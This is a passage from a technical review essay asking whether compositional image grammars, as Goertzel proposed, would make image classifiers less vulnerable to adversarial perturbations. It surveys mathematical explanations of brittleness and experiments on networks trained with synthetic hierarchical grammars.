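For the remedy to work, a network must do more than contain a readable parse of the image. The parse has to stay correct under perturbation, and the network's answer has to depend on it. Suppose a network computes a parse $\pi(x)$ of the image $x$ and derives the label from the parse alone, so that $f(x) = h(\pi(x))$. If a perturbation $d$ leaves the parse unchanged, so that $\pi(x+d) = \pi(x)$, the label cannot change either. But a readable parse is not guaranteed to stay the same. An attacker can target the part detectors, and the network's activity may then contain a readable parse of a cat when the picture shows a dog. A network could also have a correct parse in its middle layers and not use it, because its last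 layers rely on some shortcut.

Recognizing a dog by its many parts does not automatically protect a classifier from attack under the $\ell_\infty$ limits that most benchmarks use. Suppose the label changes only if the attacker fools $k$ part detectors that look at separate patches of the image, and fooling each one takes a change of Euclidean length $r$. The combined change then has length $r\sqrt{k}$, so fooling nine detectors takes a change three times as long as fooling one. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, however, only the largest change to any pixel value counts, so altering all nine patches takes no larger a change than altering one.

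Proposition 2 needs to be more precise before anyone can test it. It has to be limited to accurate networks, because a program that gives each of 1,000 categories a confidence of 0.1%, whatever the picture, avoids both pathologies but represents nothing. It also has to allow for degrees. Even the most robust models in Bunzel's comparison lost accuracy under attack, so if "avoid" means never failing, none of them can serve as a counterexample. A more testable version would be that, among networks with equal accuracy on clean images, those with higher robust accuracy have more readable decompositions.

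Proposition 2 covers both pathologies together, but a classifier can have one without the other. For example, a grammar might always put dogs on dark backgrounds and cats on light ones, and a classifier might use only the picture's average brightness. A perturbation of at most 4/255 per pixel value can change the average by at most 4/255, so it cannot change the label if the two categories are far enough apart in brightness. This classifier is not brittle in Goertzel's sense, although it does not represent parts. But it can label a blank white sheet "cat" with high confidence, so it still has the random images pathology. The example suggests that resisting small perturbations does not require a grammar. Goertzel's case is more plausible for fooling images, where the network has to detect that something is missing.

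"Readable" is the hardest term to define. A powerful enough decoder can find the nose in almost any network's activity, and even in the raw pixels, because it can do the recognising itself. A decoder that is too weak may miss a decomposition that the network does contain. Anyone testing Proposition 2 therefore has to choose the decoder before seeing the results, or either side can blame the decoder for a result it doesn't like.

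### Why OpenCog needed parts

Another reason Goertzel wanted readable states was his work on OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones its designers did not anticipate. OpenCog stores its knowledge in a network of labelled and weighted links called the Atomspace. One of its components, Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws uncertain conclusions from those links.

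When OpenCog controlled characters in a virtual world, the game supplied the coordinates of every object. To control a robot, it would need a vision system whose output a logic program could use. In *A Novel Strategy for Hybridizing Subsymbolic and Symbolic Learning and Representation*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a layer of parts and spatial relations between a deep network and the reasoning system. He thought that passing the network's numerical states directly to the reasoning system would be inadequate, partly because logic programs are poorly prepared for a stream of numerical vectors, and partly because the reasoning system's conclusions could not then influence what the network perceived. In the proposed layer, a face would include two horizontally aligned eyes, at any distance from each other. The deep networks he had in mind divided the picture into fixed regions, which made such a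 flexible pattern cumbersome to represent.

Other researchers who wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning had a similar requirement. In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a neural network turns raw sensor data into a compositional representation, which a symbolic program uses to choose actions. *Symbol Grounding via Chaining of Morphisms* (2017), which came out of work on robots controlled by OpenCog, systematically maps the grammar of a sentence to logic, and logic to perception and action. This mapping requires structured perceptual representations.

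Goertzel's central thesis is that the networks' internal representations make them both easy to fool and hard to connect to a reasoning system. This shared cause is a further hypothesis, and success on one problem would not be evidence of success on the other. A logic program could make good use of readable parts even if a perturbation could still change them, in which case it would reason correctly from the wrong parts.

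### Mining DeSTIN for a grammar

Goertzel and colleagues tried to extract a grammar from DeSTIN, a deep learning system. Itamar Arel and colleagues had designed DeSTIN as a hierarchy of nodes, each covering one region of the image over a stretch of time. The lowest nodes take pixels as input. Every node sorts its inputs into clusters, represents each cluster by its centre, or "centroid", and passes its estimate of which clusters fit best to the node above, which sends context back. Goertzel (2012), in *Perception Processing for General Intelligence*, described this as a fancy version of nearest-neighbour search, applied at several levels.

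His plan for finding a grammar in such a system had several steps:

1. Show DeSTIN many images and save its state for each one.
2. Translate each state into simple statements, such as "node N has centroid 5" or "node M is the northern neighbour of node N".
3. Use a pattern-mining program called Fishgram to find combinations of statements that are true together unusually often.
4. Pass these patterns to the logic component, which can generalise them.
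5. Add the results to DeSTIN's library, so that its nodes look for them in new images.

In Goertzel's example of generalisation, centroid 5 corresponds to a person's nose and centroid 617 to a rabbit's. DeSTIN may represent the two quite differently, but OpenCog may have learned that people call both of them "noses". It can then infer that a pattern involving one probably has a counterpart involving the other.

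His example of a target pattern is a small And-Or graph: a face has either two eyes next to each other or a pair of sunglasses, above a nose, which is above a mouth. DeSTIN's centroids cannot express the "or" directly, so it would need separate sets of centroids for the two cases. Fishgram would not supply the "or" either, because it looks for statements that are true together, which yields And-nodes, and eyes and sunglasses seldom occur together on the same face. Something else would have to supply the Or-nodes, presumably the kind of reasoning that links the two noses.

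Goertzel acknowledged that most of the ideas in the 2012 paper had not yet been turned into working software. He called it an open question whether such patterns are really critical for human-like vision, and noted that they would be a needless complication if the images didn't contain them. *Integrating Deep Learning Based Perception with Probabilistic Logic via Frequent Pattern Mining* (O'Neill, Goertzel and Sanders, 2013) reports a first experiment. The researchers gave DeSTIN images of typed letters, mined its states for recurring subtrees, and passed the relationships between subtrees and images to the logic component. They called the results "simple illustrative examples".

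In 2015 Goertzel wrote that the mined labels appear to work like an image grammar in simple cases, but that it was unclear how general or robust this was. This is weak evidence that a grammar can be found in a deep network's states, but it doesn't show that such a grammar would make perception less brittle. The typed-letter experiment predates the first description of adversarial perturbations, and the 2015 paper does not report testing DeSTIN against them. Typed letters are also an easy case, since every "A" in a given font has the same strokes in the same places.

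### Goertzel's later work

Goertzel still calls for compositional states, though with less emphasis on vision. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023), he again attributed the practical weaknesses of AI systems to their architecture, this time focusing on large language models. He judged that models trained on images, sound or video as well as text still had a "fairly mediocre" grasp of the non-linguistic data. In his experience, the music generator MusicGen could produce an Afghan-style melody or a neoclassical metal melody, but could not consistently produce an Afghan-style melody played on neoclassical metal guitar, which is a failure of compositional generalization. He called his observations anecdotal, and they concern models from mid-2023 that newer ones have since surpassed.

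His more recent designs also change how networks learn. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) builds on a method in which each part of a network reduces its own prediction errors, with no error signal passed back from the top. This continues the interest in alternatives to standard training that he had shown in 2015. Goertzel (2025), in *ActPC-Geom*, adds "compositional hypervectors", which are long vectors with mathematical operations for combining them. One such operation, binding, ties an attribute to an object. If $\otimes$ stands for binding, the scenes

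$$\text{red} \otimes \text{circle} + \text{blue} \otimes \text{square} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{blue} \otimes \text{circle} + \text{red} \otimes \text{square}$$

have different vectors, so the binding problem that defeats a plain sum does not arise. Goertzel expects these vectors to lead to better compositional reasoning, for example in answering questions. He calls the whole approach speculative, and improved reasoning would not in any case settle whether such vectors make image recognition harder to fool.

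### The combinatorial explosion

Yuille and Liu argue for grammars from the sheer number of possible scenes. They describe a graphics program that draws a single object using 13 parameters, such as camera position, lighting and texture. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can draw

$$1{,}000^{13} = 10^{39}$$

different images. A person sees roughly $10^9$ images a year, at 30 per second. Adding more objects makes the number grow exponentially, and so does allowing other things to hide parts of them. No dataset can cover this space, so Yuille and Liu think it highly unlikely that deep networks in their 2018 form could deal with it.

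Compositional models are appealing because they don't need examples of every combination of parameters. A system that could learn the effect of each parameter separately would need to see only $13 \times 1{,}000 = 13{,}000$ parameter settings. Yuille and Liu quote the mathematician Stuart Geman's quip that "the world is compositional or God exists". The idea is that nobody could learn to see from a limited number of examples unless the world consisted of reusable parts or someone had wired in the knowledge beforehand.

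The number $10^{39}$ somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because most of those images are nearly identical to thousands of others and a network can interpolate between similar views. Coarser steps don't remove the problem, though, since ten values per parameter still give $10^{13}$ images. Yuille and Liu describe a network as a dictionary of image templates that interpolates well between known patterns but cannot go far beyond them.

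Yuille and Liu have evidence that the gaps matter. In one experiment, a detector trained on photographs looked for a sofa in computer-generated scenes. From one direction, it scored a perfect 1.0 with the camera 30 degrees above the horizontal, and 0.1 at 60 degrees. They suspect that certain viewpoints were overrepresented in the training photographs. They also cite work on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A compositional model that represented shape and appearance separately did well on these, and much better than deep networks. The model's part detectors proposed letters, and it then checked each proposal from the top down, much as Zhu and Mumford's parser does. Letters suit such a model unusually well, because a few strokes describe them almost completely.

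Networks can also misidentify objects in unfamiliar surroundings. When researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, a network mistook the monkey for a human and the guitar for a bird. Presumably it had learned that humans are more likely than monkeys to carry guitars, and that birds are more common than guitars in a jungle. It is less clear that a grammar would avoid this mistake. Zhu and Mumford's formalism penalises pairs of objects that rarely occur together, so a grammar that learned its relations from the same photographs would also count the guitar as evidence against the monkey. It could still recognise the monkey if its evidence for the face and tail were strong enough.

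All of these failures involve new combinations, new viewpoints or hidden parts. An adversarial perturbation can fool a model without any of these, so a model could handle every one of the $10^{39}$ scenes and still be vulnerable to attack.

Yuille and Liu expect compositional models to be harder to fool than deep networks, because such models can generate the objects they recognise and people can inspect how they work. But they also acknowledge that an attacker can defeat any vision algorithm, and that most other algorithms would be much easier to attack than deep networks. The two claims are partly compatible, because designers who can inspect a model's structure can work out where it will fail and test those cases first, as engineers do with aircraft, even though inspection doesn't remove the weak points.

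### Built in or learned

Several other researchers have argued for built-in structure on grounds other than brittleness. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) lists ten concerns, including that deep learning has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, and concludes that general intelligence will also require other techniques. In an essay for the science magazine Nautilus, he recalls having said earlier that the most powerful AI systems use deep learning as only one element among many. Marcus would put other components alongside the network, whereas Goertzel also wants to change what happens inside it. But components that reason about parts must get those parts from somewhere, so Marcus's approach may need something like Goertzel's.

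Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017) note in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that people can learn from very few examples. Someone who has seen a single unfamiliar vehicle can recognise another of the same kind, pick out its parts and imagine a different design. They argue that these abilities require representations that are causal as well as compositional. A handwritten letter, for example, is produced by a sequence of pen strokes, and a learner who recovers the strokes can write the letter in a new way. Their argument is about learning quickly and does not depend on the existence of adversarial perturbations.

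Geoffrey Hinton asks how a neural network could represent parse trees when every picture has a different one and the network cannot wire up new units for each picture. *How to Represent Part-Whole Hierarchies in a Neural Network* (2021) describes a hypothetical system called GLOM, which takes up ideas from Hinton's earlier capsule networks. Each small patch of the image has several vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. A patch on the tip of a nose might have one vector for the nose and another for the face. Neighbouring patches influence each other until those that belong to the same face have nearly the same face vector. An island of matching vectors then acts as a node in the parse tree. GLOM would satisfy Goertzel's Proposition 2 almost by design, since anyone could read the parse by finding the islands. Hinton hoped that it would make networks easier to interpret.

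The opposing view is that nobody needs to build the structure in, because training will produce it. Even Yuille and Liu's paper contains support for this view. They report that networks trained to classify scenes develop filters that roughly correspond to objects, and that networks trained on objects develop features that roughly correspond to parts. In networks trained on vehicles, researchers found regular patterns of activity for what people would call vehicle parts. Yuille and Liu describe these findings as encouraging but "fairly impressionistic".

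Opinion has shifted somewhat since then. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) took networks' failures to reuse knowledge systematically as a sign that they do not learn compositional representations, and concluded that they learn mostly surface statistics. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern networks show much of the compositionality and rapid learning once credited only to symbolic systems, citing as one example a generated picture of a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. But it adds that these networks learned from data that symbolic systems had produced. Because photographs lack the grammar that sentences have, success with language is limited evidence about what a network will learn from pictures alone.

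Linas Vepstas of OpenCog also objected to built-in structure. In *Sutton's bitter lesson*, a mailing-list discussion, Vepstas (2020) responded to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He agreed with Goertzel that deep networks miss important patterns, but he rejected assembling a mind from designed components and considered handwritten grammars as much of a dead end as neural networks. He wanted programs to learn grammars from data, and admitted that his own assumptions about patterns might one day run into the same problem.

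The case for Goertzel's remedy depends heavily on which networks learn to decompose images into parts on their own. If ordinary training produces readable decompositions in networks that attackers can still fool, then a network can have a decomposition without a built-in grammar, but having one isn't enough to make it robust. The remedy remains viable only if the decompositions in brittle networks are missing, incomplete or unused.

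## Mathematical explanations of brittleness

Whether representing objects as parts would make a classifier harder to fool depends on why small changes to an image flip its answers. Researchers have traced brittleness to small changes that add up over many pixels, to useful but fragile features, to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and to features that interfere with each other inside a network. These explanations overlap, but they have different implications for image grammars.

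### Many tiny changes that add up

Researchers initially attributed brittleness to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are brittle because they are too linear.

Take a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$ for an image $x$ of $n$ pixel values. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\epsilon$ does best by moving every value in the direction of its weight, so that $d = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. The score then rises by

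$$w \cdot d = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect grows with the number of pixels, although no single pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, which for GoogLeNet is about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The score then rises by $0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 10.5$. If the score is the difference between two categories' scores, the softmax multiplies the odds by $e^{10.5}$, or more than 36,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size they typically shift the score by only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n} \approx 0.03$. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

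For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced $w$ with the gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the network's error. One step along the signs of the gradient was often enough to make the network misclassify an image. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, this step raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Training on such images reduced the rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%. The same step raised the error rate of logistic regression, a linear model with no hidden layers, from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling 3s from 7s.

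There are two good objections to the linear account of adversarial examples. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that the clean score $w \cdot x$ also grows as pixels are added, so the attacker's change to the score need not grow faster. Whether it does depends on how far the pixels' contributions to the clean score share the same sign. In an ordinary picture, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, whereas those of the attacker's perturbation never do. For deep networks, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many linear pieces of the network, more than a random path does. The linear account is therefore exact for linear models but only a useful approximation for deep ones.

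If this account is right, a grammar would help somewhat. Zhu and Mumford also score a parse with a sum, but it has far fewer terms than the image has pixels. The choice at each Or-node is all-or-nothing, so a change too small to alter any choice leaves the parse the same. The part detectors lack this protection, because a detector that reads a colour patch of 20 by 20 pixels still adds up 1,200 values.

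### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attackers exploit real information about the categories. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two categories labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

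$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose every cat photograph contained a faint pattern that shifted pixel values up or down by 1/255, and every dog photograph contained the reverse pattern. The pattern would identify cats perfectly, but a change of 2/255 per value would turn it into the dog pattern, while a change that small could not erase an ear. Standard training rewards a network for using whatever predicts the label, so it doesn't favor ears over the pattern.

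Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building a training set with labels that look wrong:

1. They took a training picture and chose a new label at random.
2. They perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it the new label.
3. They stored the perturbed picture with that label, and repeated this for the whole training set.

A new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet it scored 87.9%, against 96.6% for normal training. A little visible information about the new labels might have leaked into the pictures, so a stricter version chose each new label by a fixed rule from the old one. Relying on the visible object would then consistently give the wrong answer, but the new networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced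 ImageNet. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. These results are strong evidence that the perturbations carry information that generalises to ordinary pictures.

Not all adversarial perturbations exploit features of the data. Crawford and colleagues checked whether perturbations made for one network also affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If a perturbation hardly affected the others, they called it a "bug", a blind spot of that one network. By a loose criterion, 64.3% of successful attacks were bugs at a perturbation limit of 1/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. A new network trained on deliberately non-transferable attacks learned almost nothing (11.3% and 7.8% correct). *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via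 Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that adversarial perturbations also exist for networks with random weights, which have not learned any features from data.

This account supports Goertzel's diagnosis that networks rely on features people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust, interpretable models will need explicit human priors. A grammar is such a prior, but it specifies an object's parts without specifying which pixel changes should be irrelevant. Training an eye detector on patches labelled "eye" and "not eye" again rewards any feature that predicts the label, however fragile.

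Choosing better training pictures may not solve brittleness. Ilyas and colleagues constructed pictures that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these pictures produced some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% after normal training. At 8/255 it fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network's was 61.6%. The network trained on the constructed pictures still relied on fragile features, apparently because a robust feature can be made of many fragile ones. An eye, for example, could give a detector many fragile cues.

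### The geometry of many dimensions

Other researchers have looked for limits that apply to every classifier, whatever it has learned. They start from the fact that most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. On an ordinary globe, a band extending from the equator a tenth of the radius into the northern hemisphere covers about 10% of that hemisphere. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, a band of the same width leaves less than one three-millionth of the hemisphere uncovered. So if one category fills the southern hemisphere, nearly every point in the northern hemisphere is close to the boundary.

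Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a similar bound for pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a category to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible pictures. For a random picture from this category, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that a change of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$ makes it do so, is at least

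$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $U$ measures how concentrated the category's pictures are. It equals 1 if they are spread evenly over all possible pictures, and increases as they cluster.

With $\epsilon = 10$, the fraction is about $10^{-275}$, which suggests that adversarial perturbations are unavoidable unless $U$ is extremely large. At 224 by 224 pixels, if a category keeps every pixel value within 99% of its range, then $U$ is at least $0.99^{-150{,}528} \approx 10^{657}$, and the bound guarantees nothing. Real categories are far more concentrated than that. The bound also guarantees almost nothing for small $\ell_\infty$ changes.

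More pixels alone don't make images harder to defend against attack. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if MNIST images are enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows exactly as fast as the length of the image. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 was much easier to attack than enlarged MNIST digits with about the same number of values, which they attribute partly to CIFAR-10's more complex pictures. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a result that adversarial examples are not inevitable if the categories are sufficiently localised.

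The bound also assumes that the classifier labels every possible picture. A grammar can avoid this assumption by rejecting pictures that have no parse, which should help against fooling images. Rejection helps less against perturbations, because an attacker can still make the parser reject a real face.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption, that a smooth generator produces the pictures. The generator $g$ turns $d$ random numbers into an image, and moving those numbers by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$. If no category covers more than half of the generated pictures, the share that a change of length $\eta$ or less can push into another category is at least

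$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

For $\eta = 2L$, this is about 83%. After rescaling, a typical picture has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so with $L = 1$ the change is about 20% of that length for $d = 100$ and 2% for $d = 10{,}000$.

The theorem holds for any classifier, including a perfect parser and the human visual system. But an image grammar is itself a generator, and usually not a smooth one, because switching alternatives at an Or-node can change the picture abruptly. Fawzi and colleagues make the same point about generators that use a different function for each category. If the grammar leaves wide gaps between categories, the theorem does not imply that small perturbations exist. Nobody knows how well either kind of generator describes natural photographs.

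The limits also leave a lot of room for improvement. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a quarter of pictures must have a perturbation that changes their classification and whose norm is at most 10% of the picture's. The corresponding figure was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. Geometry of this kind therefore can't explain most of the brittleness of the networks they tested. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), where the two categories are concentric spheres, vulnerability follows from a small rate of ordinary errors, so better generalisation would be a defence.

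One of Fawzi and colleagues' proofs even suggests how a grammar could help. Suppose a program labels each input $x'$ by finding the closest picture $x^*$ that the generator can produce. If an attacker moved $x'$ a distance $r$ from a generated picture $x$, then $x^*$ is at most $r$ from $x'$, because $x$ itself is available at that distance. Hence

$$\|x - x^*\| \le \|x - x'\| + \|x' - x^*\| \le 2r$$

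The attack can succeed only if the generator can produce a picture from another category within $2r$ of the original, so small perturbations fail when the categories are far apart. A top-down parser does something similar when it compares predicted parts with the pixels. But it would have the same guarantee only if its grammar could generate the original photograph pixel by pixel and its search always found the closest match. Zhu and Mumford's greedy search may miss the closest match.

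### Interference between features

Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions to store them in, a condition called superposition. For example, the network ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 categories from only 512 numbers. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere. If $v_j$ is the unit vector for feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, the network reads

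$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

from its internal state $h$. The sum is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "ear" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the reading for "ear". This is the arithmetic of the linear account, applied to features instead of pixels.

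Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using an artificial task in which the correct category was the one with the largest total of several numbers. When the network had to represent 30 categories in 10 dimensions, successful attacks closely followed the direction that interference predicted (cosine similarity 0.96). When there were as many dimensions as categories, none of the 1,000 attacks tried at each strength succeeded. Interference also explained when attacks on one network would work on another. They transferred 5% of the time when each network had arranged its features differently, but 98% of the time when correlations in the training data had forced the same arrangement.

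The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. In a transformer that passed CIFAR-10 pictures through a two-number bottleneck, the predicted and actual side effects that attacks had on other categories correlated at 0.89. When the bottleneck had ten numbers, as many as there are categories, the correlation fell to 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

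Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also found signs of less superposition in robust versions of ResNet-18, but they measured this indirectly, by how well an auxiliary network could reconstruct the activity from a few features at a time. They could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness would change.

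A compositional representation could reduce interference by needing fewer features. Thirty colours and forty shapes make 1,200 combinations, too many for each to have its own perpendicular direction in a 512-dimensional space. A linear factorization needs only 70 directions, one for each colour and shape, which do fit, though it would still need a way to bind colours to shapes. Sharing parts between objects also reduces the number of directions needed, but a detailed grammar adds parts and relations that must be represented too.

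A readable decomposition does not guarantee low interference, because Stevinson and colleagues' definition of superposition requires that a decoder can still approximately recover every feature. A network could therefore satisfy Goertzel's condition and remain open to these attacks.

### Part detectors are classifiers too

A parser needs a classifier to find its smallest parts in the pixels, and an attacker may be able to fool that classifier. Breaking an eye into curves, and the curves into edges, only moves this problem to a lower level. Older kinds of classifier are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and support vector machines among the models that attackers can fool. A defender of grammars can reply that a face has several parts, so fooling one classifier should not be enough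 to make the parser misread the face.

An example with invented numbers shows when this reply works. A program accepts a face if at least three of five part detectors fire. Each detector adds up 400 pixel values with weights of $+0.05$ or $-0.05$, plus a constant, and fires if the result is above zero. In the clean picture, all five results are 0.2. The weight vector has length $0.05 \times \sqrt{400} = 1$, so the shortest change that brings one detector to its threshold has Euclidean length 0.2. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each pixel value moves by $0.2/(400 \times 0.05) = 0.01$, or about 2.5/255.

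To make the program reject the face, the attacker has to silence three detectors:

| Arrangement | Euclidean length needed | Largest change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| One detector decides alone | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Vote, separate patches | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| Vote, separate patches, two parts already hidden | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Vote, three detectors with results of only 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Vote, same pixels, identical weights | 0.20 | 0.010 |
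| Vote, same pixels, perpendicular weights | 0.35 | 0.020 |

When part detectors read separate patches, voting among them makes an attack harder only if the size of the perturbation is measured by its Euclidean length. Even that gain disappears if a scarf and sunglasses already hide two parts, because the attacker then needs to silence only one more detector. Strong detectors cannot make up for three weak ones either, because the attacker can ignore the strong ones and silence the weak ones.

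Voting works much better against random errors. If each detector independently misses its part 10% of the time, three or more miss together only 0.9% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses errors that occur together. Adding another complete classifier as a check may not help much. Under Fawzi and colleagues' assumptions, if two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of pictures, a single perturbation of length $2L$ changes both answers for at least 81% of pictures.

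Raising the voting threshold from three parts to four also involves a trade-off, because an attacker then has to forge four parts to get a blank wall detected as a face but suppress only two to hide a real face.

Only the last arrangement in the table raises the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Its detectors read the same pixels but respond to different patterns, so a change that suppresses one often strengthens another. The necessary change therefore doubles to about 5/255, above the 4/255 commonly allowed in ImageNet attacks. This protection comes from the detectors' weights, so a grammar that specifies only the parts and their positions does not provide it.

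## Experiments on data generated by known rules

Several groups have run parts of the experiment that Goertzel suggested, mostly to answer other questions. They chose the rules that generated the training data, so they could check whether a network had recovered those rules.

### A grammar of random rules

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a grammar that generates strings of symbols instead of pictures. A class label expands into $s$ high-level symbols, each of these expands into $s$ lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels, so the finished string has $d = s^L$ symbols. Every label or symbol has $m$ alternative expansions, called synonyms. A program picks the rules at random and then keeps them fixed. No two symbols share an expansion, so each string has exactly one parse. The model represents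 wholes and their parts, but not separable attributes such as colour.

A small version, with invented rules, has two classes, two levels and two synonyms:

- Class 1 becomes AB or CA.
- Class 2 becomes AC or BA.
- A becomes xy or zz.
- B becomes yx or xx.
- C becomes yz or zy.

These rules generate eight strings per class. The string xyyx parses as AB, so it belongs to class 1. Changing its third symbol gives xyxx, which still parses as AB because yx and xx are synonyms. Changing its fourth symbol instead gives xyyz, which parses as AC and belongs to class 2. Both edits change one symbol, and only the grammar determines which one changes the class.

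Larger versions quickly outgrow any training set. With eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight synonyms, pairs and three levels, the grammar generates $8^8$ strings, or about 16.8 million. Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks on such grammars and counted how many examples it took to bring the error below a tenth of the error from guessing. For networks with one more layer than the grammar has levels, the answer was close to

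$$P^* = n_c\, m^L$$

where $n_c$ is the number of classes. In the eight-symbol grammar this is 4,096 strings, or 0.02% of the total. Networks with a single hidden layer, which the researchers tested on smaller grammars, needed a fixed share of all possible strings.

Deep networks can learn from so few examples because synonyms correlate with the class in the same way. In the small grammar, yx and xx occur in the second half of a string only in class 1, and yz and zy only in class 2. The pairs xy and zz occur there equally often in both classes. A network that learns these correlations can treat each group of synonyms as one symbol, which halves the length of the string, and then do the same at the next level up.

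The formula for $P^*$ comes from estimating how many examples make the trace visible. With $v$ symbols per level, the frequency of a pair differs between classes by a relative amount of about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$. Estimating that frequency from $P$ examples introduces a relative error of about $\sqrt{n_c m v/P}$. The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$. To check that the networks learn from these frequency differences, Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every pair equally common in every class. The networks then did little better than guessing, in most cases even after training on over 90% of all strings.

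This result makes it harder to contrast learning shortcuts with learning structure. Ilyas and colleagues blamed brittleness on local patterns that predict the label, but here such patterns also lead a network to learn the grammar.

The evidence that the layers recover the hierarchy comes from swapping synonyms. Let $f_k(x)$ be the activity of layer $k$, let $P_l x$ be the string $x$ with every level-$l$ group replaced by a random synonym, and let $y$ be an unrelated string. The sensitivity of layer $k$ is

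$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\langle \|f_k(x) - f_k(P_l x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle \|f_k(x) - f_k(y)\|^2\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages. A value near 1 means that the swap disturbs the layer as much as a different string would, and 0 means that it has no effect. In trained networks, swaps at level $l$ stopped having an effect from layer $l+1$ onward. This happened at the same training-set size at which the test error fell.

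So ordinary training can recover a part-whole hierarchy that nobody built into the network, at least when the hierarchy is this regular. Insensitivity to synonyms is a kind of robustness, since swapping synonyms does not change the true class. But $S_{k,l}$ averages over random swaps, so it does not show the effect of the worst swap, which an attacker would look for. Other edits to the string often do change the true class. In the eight-symbol grammar, replacing one symbol does so about 70% of the time, because the change has an 8/9 chance of surviving each of the three levels.

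### Learning the rules level by level

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples and can then generate new ones. Unlike a classifier, which learns from labels alone, it also learns from how each symbol relates to its neighbours. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained such models on strings from the same kind of grammar. They then generated 1,024 new strings per model and checked how many obeyed the rules at each level.

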